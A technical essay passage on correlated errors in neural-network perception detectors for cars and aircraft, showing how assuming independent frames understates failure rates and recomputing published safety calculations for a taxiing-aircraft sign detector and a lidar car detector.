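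A "detectable" state that switches on and off only postpones this error, because the model assumes that every object eventually becomes detectable. Adding a permanent class of undetectable objects would keep the estimate realistic, but the size of that class would have to come from labeled data or another sensor, since these objects never appear in the detector's output. Even then, the tracker could only assign a small risk to every apparently empty stretch of road. That risk could justify driving more slowly, but it wouldn't identify a specific object to avoid.

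### Persistent errors in recent trackers

Motro and Ghosh's hidden state does not seem to have become standard. *PiVoT* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a radar tracker that can follow a thousand objects and has separate variables for whether an object exists and whether it is detectable. The tracker draws a new value for detectability at every time step, independent of the last, so it counts ten steps of occlusion as ten independent misses. This may be good enough for occasional occlusion, which is the variable's intended use.

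*Seg2Track++* (2026) uses more information, updating each object's existence probability from the detector's confidence, the overlap of the object's outline with its expected shape, and the degree of occlusion. Tracks without a matching detection decay gradually, which allows for some persistent misses. But the method still applies Bayes' theorem with the previous frame's result as the prior, which is valid only if each frame's evidence is independent of earlier evidence, given whether the object exists.

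Researchers model occlusion by other objects more directly than any other persistent cause of error. In *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (Krejčí, Kost and colleagues, 2025), the tracker lowers the detection probability, P_D, for a person who is probably hidden behind another tracked person. It averages over uncertainty about where the others are and whether they exist. If this reduces P_D from 95% to 10%, a miss multiplies the odds that the person exists by 0.9 instead of 0.05. The method outperformed comparable trackers on video, but it can only account for obstacles that the tracker knows about, and it still assumes that false detections are independent.

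A probabilistic tracker with a poorly fitting model may do no better than simple counting. Krejčí and colleagues' study of the standard model compared such a tracker with SORT, which accepts and drops tracks by counting frames. SORT did better on all seven pedestrian videos on a measure that combines position errors, misses, false reports and identity changes. In one video, the probabilistic tracker found 7,025 real pedestrian positions but reported 4,282 false ones, compared with 6,519 and 1,747 for SORT. The probabilistic tracker used a constant P_D of 52.9%, although the detection rate actually depended on how much of each person was visible. The study also found problems with the tracker's assumptions about how long people stay in view, so correlated misses are only one possible reason for the result.

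Other probabilistic trackers have been more successful. *OptiPMB* (2025) reports a nuScenes score of 0.767, a record for trackers of its kind, on a measure that averages tracking accuracy over many confidence thresholds. It notes that many other leading trackers manage tracks with counters or scores. Those trackers avoid a misleading existence probability, but a long run of errors can still make them fail.

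In some conditions, an existence probability can also separate real objects from false ones. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) describes a roadside system that produced 51 tracks, three of them false. The false tracks had average existence probabilities below 35%, while those of real objects stayed above 50%. All three false tracks came from vegetation while the experimenters shook the sensor to simulate wind. Detections that change with every shake are probably less persistent than those from fixed poles, so the result is encouraging but limited evidence.

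### Neural networks as sensors for aircraft filters

Correlated errors can also make a tracker underestimate the uncertainty in an object's position. Aircraft systems commonly use a Kalman filter, which predicts a position from a motion model and corrects it with each new measurement. The filter gives more weight to measurements with smaller expected errors and calculates the uncertainty of the result.

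Cima and colleagues propose treating a neural network as a sensor that feeds a Kalman filter. The network's errors should then average zero, have a known spread, and be uncorrelated over time. They need not be normally distributed, because the Kalman filter is still the best linear method when they aren't. Errors that repeat because training data were sparse violate these assumptions. Cima and colleagues recommend checking average errors separately in different parts of the operating conditions, so that a good overall average cannot hide a weak region, and checking the network's confidence values before a filter uses them. The public version of the study omits the detailed analysis of how the tracker and network work together, because Daedalean considers it confidential.

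Balduzzi and colleagues measured how errors correlate between frames in Daedalean's landing system. One network finds the runway, and another estimates features of its shape in the image, from which conventional software calculates the aircraft's position. The filter treats errors in successive frames as independent. For five of the features, the team calculated the integrated autocorrelation time, roughly how far apart in time two measurements must be to count as independent. Averaged over the real approaches in the training set, it was 2.7 to 3.5 seconds, so at six frames a second it takes 16 to 21 frames to get one independent measurement. These are errors in measured geometry rather than missed detections, but they are direct evidence that a network's errors can persist.

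Suppose a simple filter averages twelve frames, or two seconds of images. If the errors were independent, the average would be about 3.5 times as accurate as a single frame. If their correlation fades exponentially with an autocorrelation time of three seconds, the average is only about 1.2 times as accurate, and the true error is typically almost three times what the filter calculates.

The team called the correlation significant and recommended investigating its cause, including it in a complete analysis, or using a filter designed for correlated errors. But its simulations drew a new, independent error for each frame, and the Kalman filter greatly reduced the noise in the estimated position. The improvement would probably be smaller with the measured correlation.

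The simulations also excluded the errors from one runway, because those errors were consistently biased and would have shifted the estimated glide slope, the angle of descent. The bias probably came from a lack of training data. A filter that receives only these images cannot average out such a bias, because every frame contains it. The team suggests checking whether the assumptions hold by monitoring the difference between each new measurement and the filter's prediction. This could reveal errors that fluctuate over a few seconds. But a constant bias would soon affect the prediction as much as the measurement, so the two could agree closely while both were wrong.

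## From a per-frame error rate to failures per hour

Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, sets out the usual way to convert a per-frame error rate into failures per hour. Its example is a neural network that predicts trajectory changes for a helicopter's runway alignment system, and a frame counts as wrong if the prediction is off by more than a set tolerance. The argument has five premises:

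1. The error rate per frame, p, is the same in operation as in testing.
2. Each frame is an independent trial.
3. Harm requires at least K wrong frames in a window of N.
4. Engineers know how many such windows or encounters occur in an hour.
5. The hourly failure rate is that number times the chance of failure in each.

At f frames a second, an hour contains n = 3,600 × f frames. The thesis gives a formula for each of three cases:

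- One wrong frame causes a failure: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ
- k consecutive wrong frames cause a failure: (n / k) × pᵏ
- m wrong frames in a window cause a failure: about n times the binomial probability for one window

Dalla Corte warns that these formulas rest on strong assumptions, including independent events, and offers them only as a starting point for later work.

Both formulas are rough even if the frames are independent. The formula for consecutive errors divides the hour into separate blocks of k frames, so it leaves out runs that begin in one block and end in the next. For Daedalean's runway tracker, with a 10% miss rate and 1,800 frames, it gives a 0.36% chance of five misses in a row, while Balduzzi and colleagues calculated about 1.6%. The window formula overestimates, because windows overlap and it can count one cluster of errors several times.

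### Objections to the premises

A test set rarely contains the same mix of objects as the road. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, tested a detector on JAAD, a public set of dashcam videos. Its average miss rate for unobstructed pedestrians was 47% at heights of 50 to 75 pixels and 7% at 200 to 400 pixels. Their car has to decide whether to stop when it is 50 meters from the crossing, but most pedestrians in the videos are much closer. The average miss rate across all of JAAD would therefore underestimate the miss rate at 50 meters.

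Engineers can reply by measuring p separately for each distance and condition, and by adding a safety margin. Dalla Corte converts p to an hourly rate and then adds an allowance for weaker performance in operation. But if the true error rate is 2% instead of 1%, the calculated chance of 14 independent errors in a row rises by a factor of 2¹⁴, or about 16,000. A margin applied to p before the conversion would account for this.

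Given the strong evidence against independent frames, one option is to use only frames that are far enough apart. In Daedalean's landing system, measurements about three seconds apart count as independent, which leaves roughly 1,200 per hour instead of 21,600. That may be acceptable for estimating an average error, but not for calculating the chance of a two-second error run, which can fall entirely between two such frames. It also does not make an object easier to detect if it is hard to detect throughout the encounter.

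The number of wrong frames that causes harm is also uncertain. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, or four frames at 10 frames a second, and 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average. On recorded drives, Kaul and colleagues found that 65% to 93% of perception errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. *Modelling correlation among successive inputs in software dependability analysis* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1994) adds that repeated failures, none of them fatal alone, can together cause a mission to fail. No single K fits all these cases, but engineers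 can set K for the most demanding situation they allow the vehicle to enter, which makes the result pessimistic.

The number of encounters depends on the traffic. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, used 150 hours of drone video from German highways and found that the distribution of speeds still changed considerably with each recording they added. They also note that an automated vehicle may get into dangerous situations more or less often than the human drivers in the videos. The assumed number of encounters is still easier to defend than the other premises, because the failure rate only doubles if the true number is twice as high, whereas an error in p is raised to the power of K.

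The final multiplication gives a correct expected number even if the windows are correlated, provided that the probability per window is right. But it counts windows instead of failures. If a single failure produces a run of 20 wrong frames, the multiplication counts it seven times, because the run contains seven overlapping windows of 14 wrong frames.

### 360 wrong frames an hour

Suppose a detector processes 10 frames a second, an object is always in view, and 1% of the frames are wrong. An hour then contains 360 wrong frames out of 36,000. If harm requires 14 wrong frames in a row, the number of harmful runs depends on how the 360 wrong frames are arranged.

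| Arrangement of the 360 wrong frames | Error runs per hour | Runs of at least 14 frames per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered independently | 356 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Runs of random length, 3 frames on average | 120 | 0.6 |
| Runs of random length, 14 frames on average | 26 | 10 |
| Every run exactly 14 frames long | 26 | 26 |
| One run of 36 seconds | 1 | 1 |

The random lengths in the table follow a Markov chain.

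Counting every wrong frame as a separate failure gives 360 failures an hour, at least 14 times too many for any arrangement. Multiplying per-frame rates instead implies that the detector practically never fails. The two results differ by a factor of 10²⁶, although both start from the same correctly measured 1% per-frame error rate.

The per-frame rate does set an upper limit, by the same counting argument as for votes. The number of harmful runs cannot exceed the number of wrong frames divided by K, here 360 / 14, or about 26 an hour. This limit is too weak to be very useful, because guaranteeing fewer than one harmful run in 100,000 hours would require a detector that produces only one wrong frame in about 7,000 hours.

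### Bursts of failures in control software

Engineers who worked on control software met this problem long before neural networks became common in vehicles. A control program repeatedly reads its sensors and calculates an output, often many times a second, so one cycle corresponds to one frame. Bondavalli, Chiaradonna and colleagues argue in *A Contribution to Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant, Iterative-Execution Software* that one has to define failure over several cycles, because the controlled system can usually tolerate a short burst of errors. They expect successive errors to be positively correlated, since physical inputs such as temperature vary continuously.

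Bishop (1993), in *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles*, studied 30 known defects in two versions of a reactor shutdown program and found that each caused failures over a connected region of possible inputs. When the inputs were drawn at random in every cycle, the times between failures fitted a constant failure probability. When the inputs changed in small steps, the chance of a new failure fell as the program ran longer without one, because the inputs had moved away from the defect. The share of failed cycles was very similar in both tests.

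Let t_F be the average length of a failure burst and t_S the average time between bursts. The share of failed cycles is then:

λ = t_F / (t_S + t_F)

If the inputs change twice as fast, both times are halved and λ stays the same, but bursts begin twice as often. By the same reasoning, a car that passes the same objects at twice the speed would get the same share of frames wrong, but in runs that are half as long and begin twice as often. Bishop's programs were small, and developers had found many of the defects before the software went into use. Neural networks may also make isolated errors, so the analogy probably holds best for errors caused by sparse training data.

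Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, recommend counting bursts of failures instead of individual failed cycles. If bursts are far apart, their start times approximately follow a Poisson process, even though the failures within a burst are not independent. The consequences of failure determine what else to measure. If a spacecraft loses one photograph per failed cycle, the average number of failed cycles determines the loss. If any failure destroys the craft, only the time to the first burst matters. If the craft's inertia carries it safely through a short burst, engineers need both the frequency and the duration of bursts. A car with a tracker is closest to this last case.

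They conclude that if successive failures are positively correlated in operation, assuming independence underestimates the chance of completing a mission. This appears to contradict the 360-frame example, but it is true if the first failure ends the mission. With 1% of frames wrong, the chance of ten seconds without any error is 37% if the errors are independent and 92% if they come in runs of 14. For a vehicle that tolerates 13 wrong frames in a row, however, assuming independence is dangerously optimistic. On this point, the guidelines cite a 1996 article by Strigini on correlated failures in tests of process control software.

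The warnings seem to have had limited influence. *Effects of Failure Correlation on Software in Operation* (Goševa-Popstojanova and Trivedi, 2000) criticizes much of the literature on software reliability for still not seriously addressing dependence between successive failures. One obstacle was that the early models needed parameters that were hard to estimate. *Modelling the effects of input correlation in iterative software* (Chiaradonna and Di Giandomenico, 1997) therefore presents a model whose inputs can usually be obtained by testing.

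### Counting encounters

Strigini and Littlewood's solution for missions is to choose a longer unit, such as a whole mission phase, and to state the requirement as the probability of surviving it. The corresponding unit for a detector is the encounter. Let E be the average number of encounters per hour and q the share of encounters that contain a hazardous error run. Then:

failures per hour = E × q

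The formula follows from giving each encounter a value of 1 if it contains a hazardous error run and 0 otherwise, so that the average value is q. The number of failures in an hour is the sum of these values, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the encounters are independent. The formula requires no assumption about the frames within an encounter either, because q includes every pattern of errors that occurs there. If encounters differ, the engineer calculates E × q for each kind, such as pedestrians at night or stopped trucks, and adds the results.

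For example, suppose a car meets 100 obstacles an hour. The detector misses one obstacle in a thousand in every frame, and misses the others in 0.9% of frames at random. Its overall miss rate is 1%, as before. Nearly all hazardous encounters involve the obstacles that the detector never finds, so the car has about 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 hazardous encounters per hour, or one every ten hours. To reach one failure in 100,000 hours, q, the fraction of obstacles the detector never finds, would have to be at most one in ten million.

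Correlation between encounters does not change this average, but it changes how failures are spread over time. If fog causes most failures, a fleet may drive for months without one and then have several in one morning. The expected number of failures per hour is still an upper limit on the probability of at least one failure in that hour.

The formula works less well for long encounters. A car that follows the same truck for an hour has only one encounter, and q grows with every minute of following. Multiplying the share of time spent following by the rate at which hazardous error runs begin works better in that case. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) similarly distinguishes between continuous and discrete operation when estimating failure rates and probabilities for perception components.

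### Perception errors and dangerous situations

Oboril and colleagues calculate collisions from two quantities, the rate of perception errors, λₚ, and the probability of being in a dangerous traffic situation, pₛ:

λ = λₚ × pₛ

The mean time between failures is 1/λ. By one estimate, a car on the highway spends 19.9% of its time in situations where a severe miss of the vehicle ahead could cause a collision. A target of one severe collision per million hours then allows about five severe misses per million hours. Human drivers on German highways have about one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours.

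Oboril and colleagues also applied the model to PointPillars, a lidar detector, using 1.4 hours of public recordings at five frames a second. The detector made three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total. They counted each of the 17 frames as an error, which gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "errors/second"), and arrived at a mean time between failures of 1,523 seconds, or about 0.4 hours. Counting each miss as one error instead gives 2.1 errors per hour and about 2.4 hours between failures.

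The team acknowledges this weakness. Their model treats every frame as a new situation, so one miss lasting 500 frames affects the result as much as 100 misses lasting five frames each. They do consider duration when analyzing false alarms, which they leave out of the highway example because an alarm must last more than a second to have noticeable consequences, but they count even a single-frame miss in full.

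Counting only the three misses goes slightly too far in the other direction, because a dangerous situation can also begin while an error is already under way. If errors begin at rate rₑ and last Dₑ on average, and situations begin at rate rₛ and last Dₛ on average, independent errors and situations coincide at a rate of:

rₑ × rₛ × (Dₛ + Dₑ)

The Dₛ term covers errors that begin during a dangerous situation, and the Dₑ term covers situations that begin during an error. If dangerous situations last five seconds on average, the PointPillars figures give about 0.52 coincidences an hour, or one every 1.9 hours. The frame count gives 2.4 an hour, nearly five times as many. Both results are far worse than human driving, as expected for an academic detector that finds about 90% of objects.

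Counting frames is therefore pessimistic as long as errors and dangerous situations are independent, but they often won't be. Suppose a car spends 90% of its time in clear weather, with one error per hour and a dangerous situation 10% of the time. It spends the other 10% in fog, with ten errors per hour and a dangerous situation 30% of the time. Multiplying the overall averages gives 1.9 × 0.12, or 0.23 dangerous errors per hour. Multiplying within each condition and then averaging by time spent gives 0.39. The difference is the covariance between the error rate and the danger, which the product of the averages leaves out.

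Oboril and colleagues' full model adds up separate products for different driving conditions and speed ranges, so it can correct for this if those categories are narrow enough. Some dependence would remain however finely the categories were split by weather or speed, because a miss can itself make an ordinary situation dangerous. For example, a car that misses a vehicle slowing gently ahead does not slow down.

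Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, state that a hazardous environment may be harder to perceive and that perception errors may create new hazards. Oboril and Buerkle worked on both this model and the earlier one. The new model starts from hazards instead of frames. Each time the car has to brake, perception may recognize the hazard at once, detect it late, or overlook it. The probability of overlooking a hazard has nearly the same role as q in the encounter formula. In the model, the overlooked period lasts 0.8 to 2.9 seconds on average, depending on speed and location.

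When perception overlooked one hazard in a thousand, the model predicted a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving and a 0.12% chance of a minor one. Popov and colleagues also concluded that the delay before a late detection has a negligible effect on safety. The apparent conflict with evidence that long gaps are dangerous comes largely from their assumptions. Most of their experiments rule out an accident while the hazard is still overlooked, and the others give such an accident a very low rate.

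The accident figures depend on similar assumptions. If the car meets 100 braking situations an hour, it would overlook about 900 hazards in 9,100 hours, and only about two in a million of these would lead to an accident. The true share may be small, since many such situations are mild and resolve themselves. Still, in the highway simulations with a disappearing vehicle, more than a quarter of the runs ended in a collision. Popov and colleagues say that some accident rates of this kind may be impossible to measure accurately, so they vary them to see how much the result changes. The model's structure is clearly better than counting frames, but the accuracy of its predictions depends on the accuracy of these assumptions.

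### Standards and requirements for sequences

Standards leave much of this conversion to the manufacturer. Popov and colleagues describe two ISO documents as "guardrails": ISO 21448, which covers the performance limits of systems that work as designed, and ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 document on AI in vehicles. In their view, how to prove that a vehicle is safe enough remains an open question.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. In a thesis, Dalla Corte lists nine expected ways of complying with the guidance's safety assessment objectives, including choosing performance metrics, estimating how well a network generalizes, and linking both to the safety assessment. None of the nine headings is about the order of errors in time, but under the one on identifying uncertainties, Dalla Corte notes that consecutive errors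 are not independent and proposes a correlation analysis. Dalla Corte also doubts whether hourly targets designed for random hardware failures suit AI.

Gauerhof and colleagues require that a detector not miss any object in more than one in five frames of a video sequence. Their justification is that the next component in the system ignores changes that last a single frame. But they don't specify the length of the sequence. Over three seconds of video at 30 frames a second, a detector could miss a pedestrian in 18 consecutive frames, or 0.6 seconds, and still comply. If the rule applies to every five consecutive frames, two misses in a row would violate it, which fits the justification much better.

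In the next step of their analysis, they again leave out the order of the errors. They interpret the requirement as a general demand to avoid misses and derive from it only that people must label every pedestrian in the data correctly. JAAD's labels follow each pedestrian from frame to frame, but the team could not check the requirement itself because they did not have the software to evaluate the detector on sequences. They left this for later.

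*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a prototype emergency braking system in a simulator, adapts the requirement and makes it more precise. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images taken at 10 frames a second, the system may miss a pedestrian within 80 meters in at most one image. A separate requirement limits the miss rate to 7% within 50 meters. If a detector missed 7% of frames independently, 4.2% of its sequences would contain two or more misses, so it would fail the sequence requirement, which allows only 1%. With independent errors, it could miss at most about 3.3% of frames and still pass. The sequence requirement is therefore stricter for such a detector, and it also covers more distant pedestrians.

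A sequence of five images lasts half a second, and the braking system begins to check for a pedestrian when a collision is less than four seconds away, so an encounter can contain up to eight separate sequences. If the 1% of sequences that fail are spread independently over all pedestrians, about 8% of encounters contain at least one failed sequence, usually with good sequences before and after it. If the failed sequences all belong to the same pedestrians, the system still meets the requirement but never detects one pedestrian in a hundred.

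## Two published safety calculations recomputed

Two published safety arguments give enough detail to recompute them without assuming independent frames. One derives the permitted miss rate of an aircraft's sign detector from a safety target. The other calculates the chance of a crash from the measured miss rate of a car's lidar detector. Both use the binomial formula to get from single frames to the whole encounter.

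### A No Entry sign at 30 knots

The aircraft case first appeared in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). The system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect No Entry signs, and it can warn the crew or apply the brakes. Pai later revised the safety assessment and considered only the warning.

The warning has to come early enough for the pilot to stop. The design assumes a taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 meters per second), a reaction time of 3 seconds, a deceleration of 6 meters per second squared, and a detection distance of 85 meters. The aircraft covers about 46 meters while the pilot reacts and 20 meters while braking. That leaves about 19 meters, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to recognize the sign. The vote uses 12 images, so the detector must process about ten images per second.

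Many causes of error last longer than 1.2 seconds. The errors in Daedalean's landing system took about three seconds to become independent, although they were errors in runway geometry rather than missed signs.

The target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one missed sign in 5,000, comes from a budget of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The safety assessment halves this budget because an average flight encounters two signs.

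### From the target to a 10% miss rate

The 6-of-12 vote fails when the detector misses seven or more of the 12 images. If the images are independent and the detector misses 12.4% of them, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, exactly the target. Pai sets the maximum miss rate slightly lower, at 10%, which reduces the failure probability to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from exactly seven misses. The 10% requirement therefore leaves a safety factor of four, provided the images are independent.

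The permitted miss rate would fall to about 8% if the software required seven detections and rise to about 17% if it required five. Pai reports that Dmitriev and colleagues required five and allowed a miss rate of 19%, which they calculated with a Poisson distribution while acknowledging that a binomial would be more precise. For that combination, the binomial formula gives a probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is twice the target but matches the budget before it was halved to cover two signs.

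The formula also assumes that the miss rate is the same in all 12 images. Pai justifies this by saying that the images all come from the same process, but the miss rate probably falls as the aircraft approaches and the sign looks larger. By Hoeffding's 1956 result, a falling rate only makes the calculation more pessimistic, so the more serious concern is the assumption that misses are independent.

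### The vote under a beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model gives each sign its own miss rate, q, drawn from a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. It is a mixture, like the one with clean and faded signs, but difficulty varies continuously instead of taking only two values.

Two positive numbers, α and β, determine the shape of the distribution. They are related to the average miss rate and the within-encounter correlation by:

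- p = α / (α + β)
- ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

The chance of exactly j misses in N images is:

P(j misses) = C(N, j) × B(α + j, β + N − j) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, which statistical software can calculate. For p = 10% and ρ = 0.05, α is 1.9 and β is 17.1. The probability is 1.6 × 10⁻³ for seven misses and 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ for eight, and the sum from seven to twelve is 2.2 × 10⁻³. For ρ = 0.2, α is 0.4, β is 3.6, and the sum is 2.6 × 10⁻².

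| Correlation ρ | Chance of a missed sign at a 10% miss rate | Compared with the target | Highest miss rate that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 times | 12.4% |
| 0.01 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.9 times | 10.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 11 times | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.6 × 10⁻² | 130 times | 0.14% |

A correlation of about 0.011 uses up the safety factor of four. At a correlation of 0.05, the chance of a missed sign is 43 times as high as with independent images, even though 12 such images are still equivalent to almost eight independent ones by the formula for the effective number of frames.

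Each miss makes the next one more likely. After j misses in j images, the chance of another miss is (α + j) / (α + β + j). At ρ = 0.05, this chance rises from 10% before the first image to 14.5% after one miss and 32% after six. At ρ = 0.2, it reaches 64% after six misses.

At ρ = 0.05, hardly any signs have a miss rate above 50%, and most of the failures come from signs that the detector misses in 20% to 40% of images. An engineer watching test footage of such a sign would see the detector find it most of the time and might not consider it a problem. At ρ = 0.2, about 2.3% of signs have a miss rate above 50%.

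The beta distribution is convenient, but nobody has shown that it fits airport signs. Other mixtures with the same overall miss rate and a correlation of 0.05 give different results. If the detector always misses 0.55% of signs and has a 9.5% miss rate on the rest, the vote fails for 0.56% of signs. If it has a 14.5% miss rate on 69% of signs and never misses the rest, the vote fails for 0.037%. Even the lower figure is almost twice the target, so the conclusion that a correlation of 0.05 pushes the failure rate above the target doesn't depend much on the beta distribution.

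ρ is unknown for this detector. The traffic-sign vote of Groß and colleagues suggests a value of about 0.45, though this is partly due to its artificial image defects. Assuming 0.2 is therefore not extreme.

Lowering the threshold to 4 detections in 12 images would meet the target at ρ = 0.05, where the vote would fail for 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ of signs. At ρ = 0.2, no threshold would meet it, because the detector would miss 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ of signs in all 12 images. A lower threshold would also let through more false alarms, which Pai leaves for later work.

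The results can be converted to hourly rates because the safety assessment assumes two signs in an average four-hour flight, or half a sign per hour. If every sign called for a warning, the system would miss 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ warnings per flight hour with independent images, 1.1 × 10⁻³ at ρ = 0.05 and 1.3 × 10⁻² at ρ = 0.2. At a correlation of 0.05, the sign detector alone would therefore slightly exceed the limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour for failure of the alert.

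### Can verification repair the assumption?

Pai relies on later verification with correlated images to make up for the assumption of independence, but also argues that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction". That argument fails because a miss rate of at most 10%, which Pai requires, is neither sufficient nor necessary to meet the target. If ρ is 0.05, a detector with a miss rate of only 5% misses 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ of signs, which is more than the target allows. Conversely, a detector that misses exactly every third image has a miss rate of 33% but always finds the sign in eight of 12 images, so the vote never fails.

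If the network's average miss rate is fixed at 10%, correlated errors can be much worse than random ones. The bound from counting misses allows the vote to fail for up to 17% of signs. To guarantee the target under any correlation, the miss rate would have to be at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, about a thousand times lower than the 12.4% that the binomial formula allows. Pai also argues that requirements based on random errors are the minimum that the system needs, because random errors lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. But the average miss rate differs between those two cases, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of correlation.

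The argument from verification is sound, but all the proof must then come from a single test. Of Pai's ten requirements, five concern the network's average performance on single images and two define how the vote works. Two more set the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs and the matching minimum for signs found. Testing against that limit requires no assumption about how misses are related, and a system that passes is good enough whatever its miss rate per image.

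The remaining requirement limits the share of missed images in a 12-image window to 18.7%. Pai gets this figure by adding one standard deviation to the average share of misses in the binomial model. The limit guards poorly against clustered misses. If it applies to each window, it allows at most two misses. A detector with a 10% miss rate and independent errors would break it in 11% of windows, although its vote almost never fails. A detector that misses one sign in ten in every image would break it in 10% of windows. The limit therefore doesn't distinguish a detector that easily meets the safety target from one whose failure rate is 500 times the target. If the 18.7% is instead an average over many windows, it is looser than the 10% requirement and adds nothing.

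The 10% figure is still useful during development because developers need a goal for the network before the rest of the system exists, and a network that misses the sign in half of all images is clearly not ready. But a supplier could deliver a network that meets every requirement for single images, and the manufacturer would discover only in the final test that the system misses too many signs.

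A better requirement would apply the limit to each sign separately instead of to the average over all signs. If the detector misses each sign in at most 12.4% of images, and its misses are independent for a given sign and set of conditions, the vote meets the target. This would rule out the faded sign. It would not cover a brief condition such as glare, which can spoil most of the 12 images during one approach to a sign that is easy to detect on all other days.

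In the second issue of its guidance on machine learning, EASA says that performance metrics should give a "conservative estimation" of how often the AI component fails, which is stricter than an average. It also suggests analyzing how later processing changes those failure probabilities, and notes that this processing usually improves performance. A 6-of-12 vote is one example, but calculating its benefit with the binomial formula is not conservative if misses are positively correlated. An applicant who followed the guidance would therefore have to measure the correlation or test the vote directly. EASA also recommends identifying the operating conditions where errors are concentrated, which would help to find faded signs, but it gives no method for calculating the effect of a vote on correlated errors.

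### Fourteen misses before a stopped car

*The missing link* works in the opposite direction, calculating a crash probability from a measured miss rate. In its scenario, an automated car drives toward a stopped vehicle at up to 40 kilometers an hour. The lidar detector PointPillars processes ten frames a second, and a tracker follows the vehicles that PointPillars finds.

Salay and colleagues worked out how many misses could cause a crash in three steps:

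1. The car should start to brake gently about 35 meters from the stopped vehicle, so that it comes to rest 4 meters short of it. At a deceleration of 2.01 meters per second squared, this takes 5.5 seconds, or at most 55 frames.
2. If braking stops partway and the car speeds up again, it must later brake harder, but its maximum is 2.86 meters per second squared. In the worst case, an interruption of 0.48 seconds, or five frames, is enough to make a crash unavoidable.
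3. The tracker loses the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, so at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses are necessary.

Any 14 misses among the 55 frames count as a crash, whether or not they are consecutive. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic, because the tracker would bridge most scattered misses.

The team measured the miss rate on frames from KITTI that show a car ahead. They measured crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 meters, separately because they expected more misses there. To allow for the limited number of frames, they used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for each miss rate. If the misses are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of at least 14 misses in 55 frames.

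| Scene | Frames | Measured miss rate | Upper limit | Chance of at least 14 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The upper limits for how common the scenes are come to 97.3% for ordinary ones and 4.3% for crowded ones. Weighting the two results by these shares gives:

0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ = 9.98 × 10⁻⁵

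The bound is thus about one crash in 10,000 approaches. Repeating the binomial calculation confirms the published figures.

Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of the bound, even though the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower there, at 4.5%, or three misses in 67 frames. The upper limit on that rate is high only because the sample is so small. Combining all the frames would have given a bound of about 10⁻⁵.

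At the measured miss rate of 5.2%, without any margin, the chance of at least 14 independent misses is 6 × 10⁻⁷. Raising the miss rates to their upper confidence limits makes the result about 165 times as high. Even a margin this large may not protect against every error in the assumptions.

### One car in a thousand that the detector never finds

Suppose the detector misses one car in a thousand in every frame, perhaps because of an unusual shape or a surface that reflects little laser light. For these cars, 14 misses are certain. The bound becomes:

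0.999 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.001 × 1 = 1.1 × 10⁻³

This is 11 times the published figure, but the average miss rate per frame rises only from 5.2% to 5.3%. In a test of 1,479 frames, the expected number of misses would rise from 77 by between one and two, which is far too few to notice.

The new miss rate is well below the 6.7% used for ordinary scenes, so the confidence margin covers it. The published bound is still too low, because the margin allows for a higher average miss rate but the calculation treats misses as random across all cars. If 1.5% of cars were undetectable, the average could stay within 6.7%, but the chance of a crash would be at least 1.5% per approach.

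The share of one in a thousand is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the true share, and the measured miss rate alone is very little evidence of it. A miss rate of 5.2% would mean a crash in 6 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches if all the misses were independent, and in 5.2% of approaches if they all came from cars that the detector never finds. Under the paper's rule of counting any 14 misses, crashes could occur in as many as 20% of approaches.

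The other pessimistic choices don't help either. Counting scattered misses as a crash makes the calculation far more pessimistic when misses are independent, since the chance of 14 consecutive misses at a rate of 6.7% is about 10⁻¹⁵. But it has no effect for a car that the detector never finds, because all 55 misses are consecutive.

A stopped vehicle can cause a crash even if the detector misses it only at longer distances. The count of 14 assumes that the tracker already follows the vehicle and can bridge nine misses. If the detector hasn't found the vehicle by the time the approaching car should brake, the tracker has no track to continue. At 40 kilometers an hour, the car needs almost 22 meters to stop with maximum braking. It comes within that distance after 1.2 seconds, so 12 misses are enough to cause a crash. A dark vehicle that the detector first recognizes at 20 meters would be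 as dangerous as one it never recognizes, and is probably a more common problem.

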